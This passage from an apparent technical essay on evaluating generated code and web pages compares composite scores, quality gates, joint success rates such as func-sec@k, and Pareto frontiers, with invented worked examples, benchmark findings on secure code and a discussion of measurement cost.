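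Schultzberg and colleagues raise practical objections to composite metrics in online experiments. Developing a good composite takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and a company with several kinds of business may need more than one. A complicated formula also makes it hard for experimenters to understand why a score changed. Composites usually leave out many of the metrics that don't need to improve but shouldn't get worse.

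### Gates, joint success rates and Pareto frontiers

The other ways of combining dimensions can favour different versions of the same page, as another invented example shows:

| Version | Appearance | Maintainability | Buttons work | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.6 | 6.0 | Yes | 5.80 |
| A | 6.6 | 5.8 | Yes | 6.20 |
| B | 7.4 | 4.9 | Yes | 6.15 |
| C | 7.8 | 6.2 | No | 7.00 |
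| D | 6.4 | 5.5 | Yes | 5.95 |

Ranking the versions by a composite of the two scores puts version C first, although its buttons don't work. A gate that requires working buttons and lets maintainability fall by at most 0.25 points excludes B, C and D, so version A is selected. The Pareto frontier among the working pages consists of the first draft, A and B, because D is worse than A on both scores.

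Small losses can still add up under a gate. If each revision may lose 0.2 points from the previous version, the total loss can reach two points after ten rounds, so the gate should compare each revision with the first draft. Gates are also unreliable when the scores for single pages are noisy. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, an unchanged page will appear to lose more than 0.25 points about 40% of the time. Tests with a definite result are therefore better suited to a gate on single pages, and a margin on a judge's scores makes more sense for averages over many pages.

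A joint success rate is the share of outputs that meet every requirement at once. If 70% of programs work and 70% are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, so the separate rates don't settle the matter. CWEval reports a joint rate called func-sec@k, the probability that at least one of k programs is both functional and secure. If c of n sampled programs are both, the estimate is

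1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two such programs among ten, the estimate is 20% for k = 1 and 53% for k = 3. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is the secure one.

Measuring how often outputs meet several criteria at once can overturn conclusions drawn from measuring each criterion separately. Kadam tested 29 techniques for secure code on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Compared with best-of-n sampling, 23 of them lowered the number of faults that a detector found, but only six raised the share of programs that were both working and secure. These counts don't account for margins of error. In another study that Kadam cites, static analyzers overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37% to 60% of the outputs they classified as secure didn't work.

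In a recent benchmark that Kadam describes, with 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, the best of six agents wrote code that was both functional and secure for only 25.1% of the tasks. That figure alone doesn't show whether the main problem was functionality or security. On SusVibes, by contrast, the gap between working and secure code points clearly to security. Evaluators should publish separate rates for functionality and security next to the joint rate.

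Adding requirements also lowers a joint rate, even if no output gets worse. If an output meets each of five unrelated requirements 90% of the time, it meets all five only 59% of the time. On RACE, a benchmark of requests about code style and structure, almost all models scored close to zero when they had to satisfy five requirements at once and still write correct code. When the rate is that low, it can't be used to tell a small side effect from a large one. Each requirement also needs a pass mark, and an output that barely misses it counts the same as one that misses it by a wide margin.

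In FrontierCode, a patch must meet the functional requirements before a weighted rubric scores its readability, documentation, modularity and adherence to the request. The benchmark reports this score alongside the share of correct patches. In Kadam's tests of current models, the two differed by 1 to 8 points, far less than the gap of about 40 points on SusVibes.

A Pareto frontier needs no weights or pass marks, but it often leaves the user with many options. If scores on different dimensions are unrelated, about three of ten versions are on the frontier with two dimensions, and about seven with four. A poor page can also stay on the frontier because it scores slightly higher than every other page on an unimportant dimension. Random scoring errors have the same effect, so an evaluator should rescore the pages on the frontier before presenting them as the best available. For comparing kinds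 of feedback, a frontier based on average scores over many tasks is more reliable than one based on the scores of single pages.

### What the measurements cost

Measuring every dimension for every version can be expensive. Kadam's experiments took 13.69 million model requests and cost $64,330 in API fees, plus $5,900 for fine-tuning, though they covered far more techniques and models than a test of one critic would. Automatic analysis was cheap enough to run on every output. For human ratings, he sampled 440 outputs before looking at any automatic scores, so the scores couldn't influence the choice.

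Human tests of maintainability take even longer. If a programmer needs ten minutes to make one change to a page, testing 600 tasks in five arms takes 500 hours. Testing a random tenth of the tasks takes 50 hours, but makes the intervals about three times as wide. With 60 tasks, the interval in the maintainability example would run from −0.46 to +0.14 if the programmers' measurements varied as much as the scores do. A sample of this size would reveal only a large loss, but it could also show whether the quicker measure tends to match the programmers' results.
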